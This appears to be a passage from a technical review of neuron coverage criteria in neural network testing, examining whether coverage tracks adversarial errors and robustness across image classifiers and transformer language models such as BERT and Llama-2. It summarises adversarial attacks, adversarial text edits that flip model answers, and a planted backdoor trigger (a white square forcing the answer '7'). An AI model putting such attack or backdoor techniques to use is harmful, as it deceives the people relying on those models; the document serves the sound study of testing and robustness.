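The effect of adding inputs is clearest in the count of top-k patterns. On ResNet-50, adding 5,000 BIM images to the 5,000 test images raised this count from 4,999 to 9,998. Doubling the set also raised the maximum possible KMNC with 10,000 sections from 50% to 100%.

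Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, measured how much coverage rises simply because there are more inputs. They started with 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which gave a ResNet-20 classifier a KMNC of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 Carlini–Wagner images raised it to 63.83%. Adding the other 5,000 ordinary test images instead raised it to 64.50%, so the adversarial images increased coverage slightly less than the same number of ordinary ones.

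In their main study, Chen and colleagues kept the size of the test set fixed. They used nine model-dataset pairs, covering image classification, speech recognition and steering a car from camera images. For each pair and each attack, they drew 500 sets of 1,000 inputs, mixing clean and adversarial ones in random proportions. They calculated the rank correlation between a set's coverage and its share of adversarial inputs, which is 1 if coverage always rises with that share and −1 if it always falls. Sets of 100 and 500 inputs gave similar results.

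The correlation for KMNC reached 0.4, the level Chen and colleagues call moderate, in only one of the 29 combinations of pairing and attack, and it was negative in 13. SNAC did best of the five neuron criteria, but its correlation reached a moderate positive level in only five combinations. The correlation was weakly positive in nine, statistically insignificant in 12 and negative in three.

The correlation depended heavily on how the images were altered. On ResNet-20, the correlation for SNAC was 0.72 with FGSM images but 0.14 with Carlini–Wagner images. Chen and colleagues explain that FGSM does not try to keep the change small, so its images tend to lie farther from ordinary ones and push neurons out of their usual range more easily. For one of the steering networks, the correlation was 0.53 when they blocked part of the camera's view and −0.65 when they altered the lighting. A negative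 correlation means the altered images covered less than the clean images they replaced. The blocking and lighting changes were random, so they are not strictly adversarial.

Chen and colleagues also looked for a link between coverage and natural errors in sets of only clean inputs. None of the correlations reached 0.4, and about 74% were not significant. This is weaker evidence against a link than it looks, because sets drawn at random contain similar shares of errors, and a correlation is hard to detect when one variable barely changes. For example, VGG-19 misclassified about 35% of the ImageNet test images, so the share of errors in random sets of 1,000 would have a standard deviation of only about 1.5 percentage points.

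Likelihood-based surprise coverage, a different type of measure, did better. It scores how unlikely an input's activations are, given the activations on training data, then divides the range of scores into sections and counts how many the test set reaches. Its correlation with the share of adversarial inputs was at least moderate for five of the nine pairings, and reached 0.99 for the steering networks. But the correlation depended heavily on where the range ended. When Chen and colleagues lowered the upper limit to exclude the highest tenth of the scores, the correlation on ResNet-20 with FGSM images fell from 0.71 to −0.86, probably because the most unusual adversarial inputs now fell outside every section, so replacing clean inputs with them lowered coverage.

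### Equal numbers of errors, different coverage

Usman and colleagues also kept the size of the test set fixed, but their results look more favourable to coverage. They took 1,000 clean MNIST images and replaced up to 10% of them with FGSM images. As the adversarial share grew, accuracy fell from 98.22% to 88.50%, and coverage rose for 10 of the 14 settings they tested. It stayed flat for NC at thresholds of 0, 0.2 and 0.75, and for one version of MC/DC, a criterion based on how changes in one layer affect the next.

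Three features of the experiment probably explain why its results differ from Chen and colleagues'. It used only one attack, FGSM, which also gave SNAC and NBC some of their best correlations in the larger study. The perturbation limit was 0.3, large enough to turn MNIST's black background visibly grey. The summary divides each setting's change by the largest change in that setting, so a tiny rise looks the same as a large one.

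A second experiment in the same paper fits less well with the idea that coverage tracks errors. Usman and colleagues trained a network to answer "7" whenever a small white square appeared in the corner of an image. They then replaced up to 10% of a clean test set with images containing the square. Accuracy fell from 98.52% to 89.60%, almost as much as under FGSM, yet coverage rose in only five of the 14 settings and fell in four. The two experiments used different networks, so the comparison is not exact, but similar numbers of errors had very different effects on coverage.

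Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) report an even clearer mismatch in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*. They tested YOLOv3, a network that locates people in photographs of crowds, on equally large sets of clean images, adversarial images, and images with ordinary corruptions.

| Images | Average precision | NC, threshold 0.25 | NC, threshold 0.5 | NC, threshold 0.75 |
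|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 43.45% | 64.81% | 56.44% | 2.55% |
| Adversarial | 28.71% | 69.27% | 57.04% | 3.38% |
| Corrupted | 25.32% | 63.66% | 56.10% | 2.49% |

The corrupted images reduced the detector's precision most but had the lowest coverage at every threshold, while the adversarial images had the highest. The attack that produced the adversarial images tries to make the detector report many false detections, which may in itself activate more neurons.

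Li and colleagues proposed an explanation for such mismatches in 2019. As Pavlitskaya and colleagues describe it, coverage criteria may be too coarse for adversarial inputs and too fine for misclassified natural inputs. Adversarial inputs are widely spread through the same regions as ordinary ones, so an adversarial image can land in sections that correctly classified images have already covered. Separating them would require a finer division. Natural errors are rare, so a test set can reach many new sections without including another error. In Li and colleagues' experiments with natural inputs, the number of errors in a test set did not correlate with its coverage.

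### Harmless and adversarial edits to text

Keeping the test-set size fixed does not separate the effect of an error from the effect of the input change that caused it. Separating them requires inputs with similar changes that leave the answer correct. Ren and colleagues made this comparison for transformers, the type of network used in current language models.

The tests covered three kinds of transformer. Encoder-only models such as BERT read a whole text at once, decoder-only models such as Llama-2 generate text one piece at a time, and encoder–decoder models such as T5 combine the two. These models are old and small by current standards, with 110 million to 7 billion parameters. The main tasks were to classify news, judge sentiment, recognise equivalent questions and decide whether one sentence follows from another.

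For each comparison, Ren and colleagues used three sets of 5,000 texts:

- original texts that the model classified correctly, with equal numbers from each class
- versions with small edits that left the model's answer unchanged
- adversarial versions, with edits that changed the answer.

In one of the researchers' examples, changing "How" to "Htow" in a question doesn't affect the model's answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" does. They used three attacks, one that edits characters, one that replaces words, and one that does both. They fine-tuned each model five times and averaged the results. To check whether adversarial texts raised coverage more than harmless ones, they ran paired t-tests on five subsamples.

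Adding harmlessly edited texts to the originals raised coverage nearly as much as adding adversarial ones, so the rise with adversarial texts does not by itself confirm the DeepGauge result. On Llama-2, adversarial texts raised SNAC from 0.451 to between 0.620 and 0.680, depending on the attack, and NBC from 0.450 to as much as 0.675. The table below shows the changes in coverage, with the figure for harmless texts first in each cell and the figure for adversarial texts second.

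| Measure | Decoder-only | Encoder-only | Encoder–decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 0.019 / 0.041 | 0.024 / 0.026 | 0.028 / 0.030 |
| KMNC, k = 100 | 0.038 / 0.042 | 0.028 / 0.029 | 0.042 / 0.044 |
| NBC | 0.216 / 0.221 | 0.193 / 0.198 | 0.208 / 0.199 |
| SNAC | 0.218 / 0.226 | 0.194 / 0.201 | 0.206 / 0.209 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.001 / 0.006 | 0.007 / 0.010 | 0.005 / 0.006 |
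| NLC | −0.019 / −0.013 | −0.007 / −0.013 | −0.033 / −0.028 |

Causality-aware coverage, a newer criterion, is the share of connections between neurons that a statistical test can recover from the neurons' activations on the test set.

Ren and colleagues' headline result is that adversarial texts raised coverage by only 0.32 percentage points more than harmless ones did, on average across all criteria and settings. Their results section gives 0.28, and the figures in their full table average about 0.23. Whichever figure is used, harmless edits account for at least 95% of the total rise.

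The small difference is probably real. Coverage changed in 26 comparisons, and adversarial texts had a significantly larger effect in 16 of them. Most of the exceptions involved NLC and its variant, or settings of NC and KMNC that were already close to their maximum.

For a few criteria, coverage rose only slightly, but errors accounted for a larger part of the rise. In decoder-only models, adversarial texts raised NC at a threshold of 0.75 by more than twice as much as harmless texts did, and causality-aware coverage by six times as much. Both ratios were much smaller in the other two kinds of model. SNAC and NBC rose by far the most, but by almost the same amount for harmless and adversarial texts.

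Even the small difference may not be due to errors alone. An attack keeps editing a text until the model's answer changes, but texts in the harmless set need not have the same number of edits. If the adversarial texts contained more edits, they would also have been less familiar to the model. However, Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over all the words in a text, which could have hidden a strong reaction to one altered word. The results therefore apply to these criteria as they calculated them, and a finer measure might find a clearer sign of the error.

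### A criterion that can fall

NLC, the variance-based criterion that can fall as a test set grows, needs no threshold. For a test set T, it adds up the absolute covariances of all pairs of neurons in each layer, including each neuron paired with itself:

NLC(T) = Σₗ Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|,

where l runs over the layers, i and j run over the neurons in layer l, and the covariances are calculated over T. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance.

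In the earlier four-neuron example, the clean image gave activations of 0.9, 0.1, 0.6 and 0, and the adversarial image gave 0.3, 0.8, 0.6 and 0. Neurons 1 and 2 have variances of 0.09 and 0.1225 over these two images, and their covariance is −0.105. NLC includes the absolute value of that covariance twice, once for each order of the pair, so the total is 0.09 + 0.1225 + 0.21, about 0.42. Adding a second copy of the clean image lowers NLC to about 0.38 because the activations are less spread out on average.

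More generally, a new input lowers a neuron's variance if its activation is within about one standard deviation of the mean. The exact condition is

|x − μ| < σ√((n + 1)/n),

where x is the new activation, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the n earlier inputs. Ren and colleagues print the fraction upside down, but this makes almost no difference with thousands of inputs.

Adding adversarial texts lowered NLC for every model and attack tested. On Llama-2, it fell from 0.180 to between 0.162 and 0.177. Harmless texts also lowered it, sometimes more and sometimes less than adversarial texts, but no difference was significant. A fall in NLC is therefore no better a sign of errors than a rise in SNAC. NLC falls because the edited texts resemble texts already in the set.

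The order-dependent variant described earlier, which Ren and colleagues call NLC+, rose under two of the three attacks on Llama-2 and fell under the third. It did not reliably distinguish adversarial from harmless texts either.

### Using coverage to find errors

Even a weak signal could help a search for errors if a program can use it thousands of times. Ren and colleagues tested this with a program that started from 1,000 texts and edited them by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. When an edited text did not cause an error but did raise coverage, the program kept it for further editing. They stopped the program after 10,000 new texts.

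| Guidance | Texts that caused an error, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None (random edits) | 1,589 |
| NC | 1,604 |
| NBC | 1,815 |
| SNAC | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Their abstract gives the gain from coverage guidance as 4.56%, but their introduction gives 3.35%. The results support the first figure as a difference in percentage points, since 20.45% of the texts caused errors with all three criteria, compared with 15.89% for random edits. The guided search therefore found about 29% more errors. No result in the paper yields 3.35%. The gain from a single criterion was between 0.15 and 2.26 points.

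This gain is larger than the difference between harmless and adversarial texts would suggest. Ren and colleagues think repeated selection amplifies a weak signal. Another possible explanation is that the guided program edited some texts several times. If the random edits always began from the original texts, the guided texts would have been more heavily altered, and heavier edits are more likely to cause errors. A control that kept randomly chosen edited texts for further editing would test this.

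### Variety without errors

Coverage responds much more strongly to variety than to errors. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 distinct texts with a set of the same size made from a tenth of those texts and slightly edited copies of them. On Llama-2, SNAC was 0.451 for the distinct texts and 0.265 for the set with copies. A third set had even more copies, which made it larger than the original set, but its SNAC was only 0.364.

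They expected coverage to be highest for the distinct texts, lower for the large set of near-copies and lowest for the small one. This order held in 26 of 33 cases for the classification tasks, and in 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation. NLC accounts for many of the exceptions, but it always scored the distinct texts highest and misranked only the two sets of near-copies. It is debatable whether more copies of the same texts should count as greater variety.

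One test of class diversity involved no misclassifications, because it used only texts that the models classified correctly. On Llama-2, 2,500 texts from one class gave a SNAC of 0.291. Adding 2,500 more from the same class raised it to 0.327, while adding 2,500 from a second class instead raised it to 0.451. Across all the criteria, coverage followed this expected order in 30 of 33 cases. Usman and colleagues found the same pattern with handwritten digits. With the number of images fixed at 800, coverage was highest in 11 of their 14 settings when the images came from all ten classes, although accuracy was about 97% both for one class and for all ten.

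Coverage therefore rises with both novelty and error, but much more with novelty. On Llama-2, replacing near-copies with distinct texts raised SNAC by 0.186, and drawing half the texts from a second class raised it by 0.124. In decoder-only models, making the edits adversarial instead of harmless added 0.008. If coverage rises after adversarial inputs are added, we can infer that the new inputs differ from the old ones, but we have almost no evidence that the difference is in whether the model misclassifies them.

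## Coverage and robustness compared across models

Coverage can help rank models by robustness only if it differs systematically between robust and fragile networks. To test this, researchers train many networks, measure the coverage and robustness of each, and calculate the correlation between the two. A strong correlation would make coverage useful for ranking even if neither caused the other.

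Kendall's rank correlation (τ) measures how closely coverage and robustness agree in ranking models. It equals the share of all model pairs that the two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it ranges from −1 to 1. When τ is 0, coverage predicts which of two models is more robust no better than chance.

The correlation between coverage and robustness depends on which models are sampled. As with the NCCR test, any measure that adversarial training changes will correlate with robustness in a mix of ordinary and adversarially trained models, even if it cannot rank the models within either group. Mixing architectures can have a similar effect. Suppose that within each of two architectures, networks with higher coverage are less robust, but every network of the second architecture has higher coverage and higher robustness than every network of the first.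 The overall correlation could be positive, yet a developer who relied on it to choose between two networks of the same architecture would pick the less robust one.

### One hundred networks

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) compared 100 image classifiers in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 14 architectures from the LeNet, VGG, ResNet and GoogLeNet families on MNIST, and all except the three LeNets on CIFAR-10, giving 25 original networks. They attacked each one with FGSM, Carlini–Wagner and JSMA, then retrained it three times, each time adding the successful adversarial examples from one attack to the training set. Including the originals and the 75 retrained networks, they had 56 networks for MNIST and 44 for CIFAR-10.

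They calculated 25 metrics for these networks, using more than 6,100 hours of GPU time. Eight measured coverage on the ordinary test images. Two measured robustness. The CLEVER score estimates the distance to the nearest error, and a global Lipschitz constant limits how much the whole network can magnify a change in its input. A robust network should have a high CLEVER score and a low Lipschitz constant. The other 15 metrics described the attacks and the effects of retraining.

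Neuron coverage (NC) correlated weakly and negatively with CLEVER on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 (τ between −0.16 and −0.29), but had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. On CIFAR-10, KMNC, TKNC and one of the surprise measures also correlated negatively with CLEVER. The only positive correlation was a weak one between SNAC and CLEVER on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, no coverage measure other than NC correlated significantly with robustness.

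If there are no ties, a τ of −0.29 means that the network with higher coverage was less robust in about 65% of pairs, and a τ of −0.16 means that it was less robust in 58%. The direction of the weakest results is uncertain. With 56 independent networks, τ has to reach about ±0.18 to be significant at the 5% level, and with 44 it has to reach about ±0.21. These networks were not independent, since each original network had three retrained descendants. Dong and colleagues also tested eight coverage measures against four robustness values (CLEVER has three versions, for different distances) on two datasets. About three of those 64 correlations would be significant at the 5% level by chance, so the isolated positive result for SNAC is weak evidence.

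Next, for each retrained network, they compared the gain in robustness with the gain in coverage from adding adversarial examples to the test set. Across both datasets they reported only one correlation, a negative one on CIFAR-10 between the change in TKNC and the change in CLEVER. Its sign is unclear, because the paper describes subtracting the enlarged set's coverage from the original set's, which would make every gain negative.

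The coverage gains also partly reflect how many successful examples each attack produced, because only those examples entered the enlarged sets and extra inputs can never lower these coverage measures. Attack success rates ranged from 25% for JSMA on the MNIST VGG networks to 94% for FGSM on the LeNets.

Dong and colleagues also compared the attack metrics with the gains in robustness from retraining. On MNIST, a network's CLEVER robustness score rose less after retraining if its adversarial examples had high wrong-class confidence (ACAC) or a large gap in probability between the top two classes (NTE). It rose more if the true class retained more probability (ACTC). On CIFAR-10, neither ACAC nor ACTC correlated significantly with the gain. The MNIST result relates confidence in the original network's errors to improvement after retraining, so it does not establish that low wrong-class confidence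 identifies a robust network.

### Weaknesses in the comparison

A weak correlation could mean that coverage is unrelated to robustness, or that the study measured robustness poorly. Both of its robustness measures have serious faults. Computing the CLEVER score for the largest GoogLeNet took 12 GPU hours, so for that family Dong and colleagues used only 50 images and 50 sampled maxima per image, instead of the original method's 500. They cite evidence that such small samples are usually accurate enough, but CLEVER is an estimate even with larger samples, and gradient masking can inflate it.

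The Lipschitz constant is a poorer guide to robustness. Dong and colleagues calculated a limit for each layer and combined these limits, which in a simple network means multiplying them, so the result grows quickly with depth. If every layer had a limit of 2, a five-layer network would score 32 and a 19-layer network 524,288, regardless of how robust they were.

Like NC, the product fails the rescaling test. For a fully connected layer, the limit is the largest sum of absolute incoming weights for any one neuron. If a network has two hidden neurons, each with absolute incoming weights that sum to 1, and one output that receives both with a weight of 1, the limits are 1 and 2, and their product is 2. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights by 3 and dividing its outgoing weight by 3 changes the limits to 3 and 1⅓. The product doubles to 4, although the network's outputs stay the same.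 A lack of correlation with this product is therefore weak evidence about coverage.

The networks may also have differed too little in robustness. Dong and colleagues added a fixed set of adversarial examples, made for the original network, to the training data and did not generate new ones as the network changed. A retrained network could therefore learn to resist those examples and still fail on new ones. None of the 25 metrics is the retrained networks' accuracy under a fresh attack, so we don't know how much robustness they gained. *An Empirical Study on Correlation between Coverage and Robustness* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), the published version of the study, adds that some adversarial examples may become harmless when a computer rounds their pixels to whole brightness steps.

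Still, the changes in CLEVER were not pure noise, since on CIFAR-10 they correlated moderately with both the overall change in clean accuracy after retraining and the share of test images that only the retrained network classified correctly. The same data showed no correlation between the changes in CLEVER and most coverage measures. Because the data were enough to detect moderate correlations, a strong link between coverage and robustness is unlikely in this sample, though a weak one is possible.

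Results also changed with architecture. The GoogLeNet networks often had correlations of the opposite sign to the LeNet and VGG networks, especially between the attack metrics and the gains in robustness. Dong and colleagues suggest that GoogLeNet differs because it tends to have more neurons per layer instead of more layers. A correlation averaged over all four families may therefore not describe any of them well.

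Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, measured how often attacks succeeded to avoid relying on estimated robustness. For eight models retrained on data with progressively higher coverage, the correlations between 12 coverage settings and the misclassification rate were all between −0.2 and 0.2. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, also describes the correlation between coverage and robustness as weak.

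### Coverage of adversarial images

Guo and colleagues found a different pattern when they measured coverage on adversarial images instead of ordinary ones. They compared four networks of the same architecture on each of two datasets. One network had ordinary training, one had adversarial training with FGSM, and one had adversarial training with PGD. The fourth used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between predictions on clean and altered images. They attacked each network separately and measured its coverage on the resulting images, using test sets of the same size.

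The table gives the results for PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy under attack | KMNC | NBC | SNAC | TKNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.0% | 95.3% | 44.6% | 40.2% | 7.5% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 26.2% | 97.7% | 43.2% | 37.2% | 11.5% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 37.7% | 97.6% | 43.7% | 35.5% | 11.4% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 47.7% | 96.6% | 30.9% | 22.4% | 13.6% |
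| SVHN, ordinary | 3.6% | 81.0% | 48.1% | 42.7% | 8.2% |
| SVHN, FGSM | 10.6% | 85.3% | 47.5% | 42.0% | 8.1% |
| SVHN, PGD | 44.9% | 86.2% | 41.7% | 30.4% | 5.9% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 51.8% | 83.6% | 38.1% | 28.2% | 7.5% |

The figures in the first column must be accuracies, although the paper's formula for this metric counts misclassified images, which would make them error rates. If they were error rates, the attack would never have fooled the undefended CIFAR-10 network, and TRADES would have made that network easier to fool.

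SNAC falls every time accuracy rises on both datasets, so τ is −1 in each case. Among these networks, higher SNAC goes with lower robustness, which counts against choosing the model with the higher score. With only four networks per dataset, however, this exact order would occur by chance one time in 24 if SNAC were unrelated to robustness. The same result on both datasets is harder to attribute to chance, but the four training methods also came in the same order of robustness on both, so SNAC may depend on the training method.

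The other measures are less consistent. NBC orders the SVHN networks perfectly by robustness but swaps two on CIFAR-10. TKNC's correlation with robustness reverses between datasets, with τ at 0.67 on CIFAR-10 and −0.67 on SVHN. KMNC is lowest for the undefended network on both datasets, which would make low KMNC a sign of low robustness.

Even that result for KMNC depends on the attack. With FGSM images, the undefended network still had the lowest KMNC on CIFAR-10, at 93.9%, but on SVHN it had the highest, at 86.4%, and TRADES had the lowest, at 82.8%.

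The pattern for SNAC also weakens under a different attack, NAttack, which searches for adversarial examples without using the network's gradients. On CIFAR-10, the undefended network had an accuracy of 0.2% under NAttack and the FGSM-trained network had 27.7%, but their SNAC values were similar, at 31.9% and 30.3%. On SVHN, the PGD-trained network was more accurate than the undefended one (45.3% compared with 34.5%) but had a slightly higher SNAC.

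Under an ℓ2 version of PGD, all four CIFAR-10 networks classified at most 0.1% of the attacked images correctly, but SNAC ranged from 5.7% for TRADES to 27.5% for the PGD-trained network. By the paper's measure of distortion, the changes were about half as large as the images. The low SNAC for TRADES might still reflect resistance to smaller changes, but it did not indicate that the network would misclassify every image.

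Even where SNAC ranks the networks correctly, it has limited practical value, because a tester has to attack each network to obtain the adversarial images and can then count the errors directly. SNAC would be useful only if it predicted how the networks would perform under a different or stronger attack, and the NAttack and ℓ2 results give little reason to expect that it does.

### Neuron sensitivity across models

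Neuron sensitivity is the average change in a neuron's output between a clean image and its adversarial version, and measuring it requires the same attack. Guo and colleagues plotted its mean for each layer of the CIFAR-10 networks. They report that networks with higher accuracy under attack usually did better on this and other structural measures. TRADES, which had the highest accuracy, was an exception because it did worse than other defences on neuron sensitivity.

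They treat this as a hidden weakness of TRADES and recommend judging models by several measures. The disagreement could equally come from a flaw in the neuron sensitivity measure, which depends on the scale of a neuron's output. If TRADES produces larger activations, its neurons may change more without bringing the network closer to an error.

Two other measures in the paper help decide between these explanations. Both estimate how much an image has to change before the network classifies it differently, but they search for that change in different ways.

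| CIFAR-10 network | Distance in random directions | Steps of an iterative attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| FGSM training | 27.0 | 64.8 |
| PGD training | 37.6 | 74.9 |
| TRADES | 36.2 | 121.8 |

TRADES performs slightly worse than PGD training in random directions, which Guo and colleagues count as further evidence that TRADES is weak. But an attacker does not choose directions at random, and the iterative attack needed far more steps to fool the TRADES network than any other. Ranking the networks by attack steps gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. These results suggest that the accuracy figures are a better measure of resistance to deliberate attacks than neuron sensitivity.

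### K-SNAC and the problem of the maximum

Woo, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *K-SNAC*, attribute SNAC's weak link with robustness to its threshold. Because that threshold is the neuron's highest value in the training data, one unusual image can set it. They replace that maximum with

thresholdₙ = μₙ + kσₙ,

where μₙ and σₙ are the mean and standard deviation of neuron n's total over the training set, before the ReLU. They set k to 1.645 or 2.326. If the totals follow a normal distribution, about 5% or 1% of inputs exceed these thresholds.

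Their analysis of the original SNAC also helps to explain the earlier results. Suppose that the training and test images come from the same distribution. For any neuron, the highest total among all of them is then equally likely to belong to any image. The neuron counts as covered if that image is in the test set, which has a probability of

number of test images / (number of training images + number of test images).

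Woo and colleagues describe the chance that any test image activates a given neuron more strongly than every training image as vanishingly small when the training set is much larger. For MNIST, with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, that chance is 14.3%. In the DeepGauge experiments, LeNet-4 had a SNAC of 13.5% on the MNIST test set, close to this prediction, but LeNet-1 had 38.5%, so the prediction is only approximate.

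The formula does not depend on the network, so a robust network and a fragile one should have roughly the same SNAC on ordinary test images. This would explain why Dong and colleagues found almost no relationship between SNAC and robustness with ordinary images, while Guo and colleagues found a clear one with adversarial images.

To test K-SNAC, Woo and colleagues used three LeNets on MNIST and three ResNets on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained each model-dataset pair separately with ordinary, FGSM and PGD training, which produced 36 networks. Measuring every network on test sets of increasing size gave 600 data points. They calculated Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and averaged them over the two network families.

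K-SNAC's correlations with the three versions of CLEVER were between −0.58 and −0.75, while SNAC's were close to zero. K-SNAC's correlations with the Lipschitz constant were 0.58 and 0.54 for the two thresholds. These K-SNAC correlations are much stronger than any that Dong and colleagues found for coverage.

Woo and colleagues conclude that higher K-SNAC means greater robustness, but their correlations imply the opposite. K-SNAC correlates negatively with the CLEVER score, which is high for robust networks, and positively with the Lipschitz constant, which is high when a network's output can change more. Taken at face value, these results make high K-SNAC a sign of fragility, as high SNAC is in the tables of Guo and colleagues.

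The correlations may be misleading. The 600 points come from only 36 networks, each contributing 10 or 20. A network's Lipschitz constant depends only on its weights, so it is the same for all of that network's points, and the repeated points add very little information about robustness. The ResNet correlations also mix three datasets, so a measure could correlate with CLEVER merely because both differ between handwritten digits and colour photographs.

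The test sets also differed. Woo and colleagues tested the ordinary networks on up to 10,000 clean images, but the adversarially trained ones on up to 20,000 images, both clean and adversarial. A difference in coverage between the two groups could therefore come from the test images.

This design also puts SNAC at a disadvantage. Woo and colleagues varied the size of the test set twentyfold, and SNAC had a correlation of 0.97 with that size. If size is uncorrelated with robustness, SNAC's correlation with robustness must lie between about -0.24 and 0.24, even if SNAC would separate the networks well on a single test set. A fair comparison would use the same number of images for every network.

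K-SNAC's low correlation with test-set size (0.14 or 0.20), a supposed advantage, may only mean that the measure is close to its maximum. Under the normal distribution that Woo and colleagues assume, each input has a 1% chance of pushing a given neuron above the higher threshold, so the chance that none of 1,000 inputs does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Even their smallest test set should therefore cover practically every neuron.

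Any remaining differences between networks would then come mostly from neurons with unusual distributions. For example, a neuron whose total is 1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so it never reaches its thresholds of 1.645 and 2.326. K-SNAC might therefore reflect the shape of a network's activations more than the thoroughness of its tests. That shape could be related to robustness, but the experiment does not isolate it.

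Woo and colleagues acknowledge that real activations are only approximately normal, that they have no theoretical rule for choosing k, and that they have not yet shown that K-SNAC helps find faults. They also did not compare K-SNAC with accuracy under attack. A better test would use the same images for every network evaluated on a dataset, count each network once, and compare K-SNAC with accuracy under attack separately for ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

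## Experiments that deliberately increase coverage

A correlation between coverage and robustness can arise because something else, such as the training method, affects both. Deliberately raising coverage while keeping everything else the same can rule this out. In practice, the only ways to raise coverage are to change the inputs or the network's weights, and either change may affect errors for reasons unrelated to coverage, so these experiments need good controls too.

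Researchers have raised coverage in three ways. Some search for inputs that activate more neurons, then count how many of those inputs cause errors. Others retrain a network on inputs found this way and measure whether it becomes more robust. Still others change the training objective so that the network has higher coverage on its training data.

### An attack with a coverage term

Harel-Canada and colleagues changed the Carlini–Wagner and PGD attacks so that they would also activate more neurons. Their version of Carlini–Wagner minimises

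α · L(x + δ) + ‖δ‖ + λ · Σₗ D(outₗ(x + δ), U),

where δ is the change to the image x, L is lower when the network is closer to an error, outₗ is the list of activations in layer l, and U is a uniform distribution. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when all the neurons in a layer are equally active and grows as the activity becomes concentrated in a few. The weight λ sets how much the attack favours even activity over its original aim.

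Neuron activity can become more even without increasing coverage. In the earlier four-neuron example, the clean activations were 0.9, 0.1, 0.6 and 0, and the adversarial ones were 0.3, 0.8, 0.6 and 0. Dividing each set by its total to make a distribution gives a D of 0.52 for the clean image and 0.36 for the adversarial one, so the adversarial activity is more even. Neuron coverage (NC) at a threshold of 0.5 is 2 of 4 for both images.

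The experiment used four digit classifiers, two CIFAR-10 classifiers and two networks that steer a car. Harel-Canada and colleagues varied λ, the layer that the new term acted on and the attack's settings, which produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. The term's effect on NC varied widely. At a threshold of 0.2, average NC rose from 61.2% to about 75% in one digit classifier, but only from 26.9% to about 28% in ResNet-56. At a threshold of 0.75, average NC fell in both steering networks.

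They then correlated NC with the attack's success rate for each combination of network, attack and threshold. Only 2 of the 64 combinations gave a strong positive correlation (at least 0.7), and both came from the same digit classifier under the Carlini–Wagner attack. The correlation was negative in 33 combinations, but strong in only one of them. Another eight combinations had no correlation value.

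The abstract's conclusion that higher coverage leads to fewer detected defects is stronger than these correlations support. At thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75, the average correlation across networks was between −0.08 and 0.09 for both attacks. For ResNet-56, the correlation was moderately positive under both attacks, at 0.52 to 0.59 for thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5.

The results for the weight λ look much worse for coverage.

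| Weight λ | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean attack success | 65% | 53% | 51% | 48% | 43% | 38% | 35% |

About 23% of the test sets nevertheless had a success rate of 100%, so the added term did not always weaken the attack.

### Less natural images and unbalanced answers

A test set is less useful if its images don't resemble those the network would process in use. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured the naturalness of the CIFAR-10 and driving images with two scores from research on image generation. Only 1 of 64 correlations strongly linked higher NC to more natural images. On the score that compares altered images with the originals, higher NC was associated with less natural images in 24 of 32 cases, although many of the PGD results were not statistically significant.

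Raising NC also skewed the network's answers. In one test, they started with 300 digits, 30 from each class, all of which the network classified correctly. They altered the images until NC was about 40% higher, after which 45% of the network's answers were "8". Images of an 8 tend to activate more neurons than images of other digits, so a search for higher coverage can succeed by making every digit look more like an 8 to the network. (The paper also reports an evenness score of 0.26 for these answers. By its definition, the score cannot be below about 0.30 if 45% of the answers are the same, so one of the two figures must be wrong.)

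Other methods of raising NC might avoid these problems, so Harel-Canada and colleagues also analysed images from two existing tools, DeepXplore and DeepTest. NC had no strong positive correlation with errors or naturalness for either tool. Some of the altered driving scenes were completely white but were still labelled with their original steering angle, which cannot be inferred from a blank image.

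### A term that competes with the attack

Attack success may have fallen from 65% to 35% because increasing coverage competed with increasing the loss, not because coverage itself is harmful. Suppose one change to an image would raise the loss by 5 and a coverage score by 0.1, while another would raise the loss by 1 and the coverage score by 0.3. An attack that maximises loss plus λ times coverage would make the first change when λ is below 20 and the second when λ is above 20. A large enough weight on almost any unrelated aim, such as making the image brighter, could lower the success rate in the same way.

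The correlations support this objection. Attack success fell steadily as λ increased, but its average correlation with NC was close to zero at three of the four thresholds. If higher coverage made attacks fail, that correlation should be negative. This evidence is not conclusive, because each correlation combines test sets with different attack settings and target layers, which could hide a modest link.

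A better test changes images only to raise coverage, with no competing aim. Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023) included such a test in *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers*. The table shows the accuracy of their ordinarily trained networks.

| Change to the images | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 93% | 82% |
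| Random noise | 95% | 88% | 80% |
| Raise coverage only | 92% | 91% | 81% |
| PGD | 24% | 7% | 13% |
| PGD with a coverage term | 90% | 88% | 79% |

Adding the coverage term made PGD almost harmless. At the weight Piat and colleagues chose, the combined attack did little more damage than changing the images for coverage alone. The coverage term had therefore largely displaced the attack's original aim, which is the competition the objection describes.

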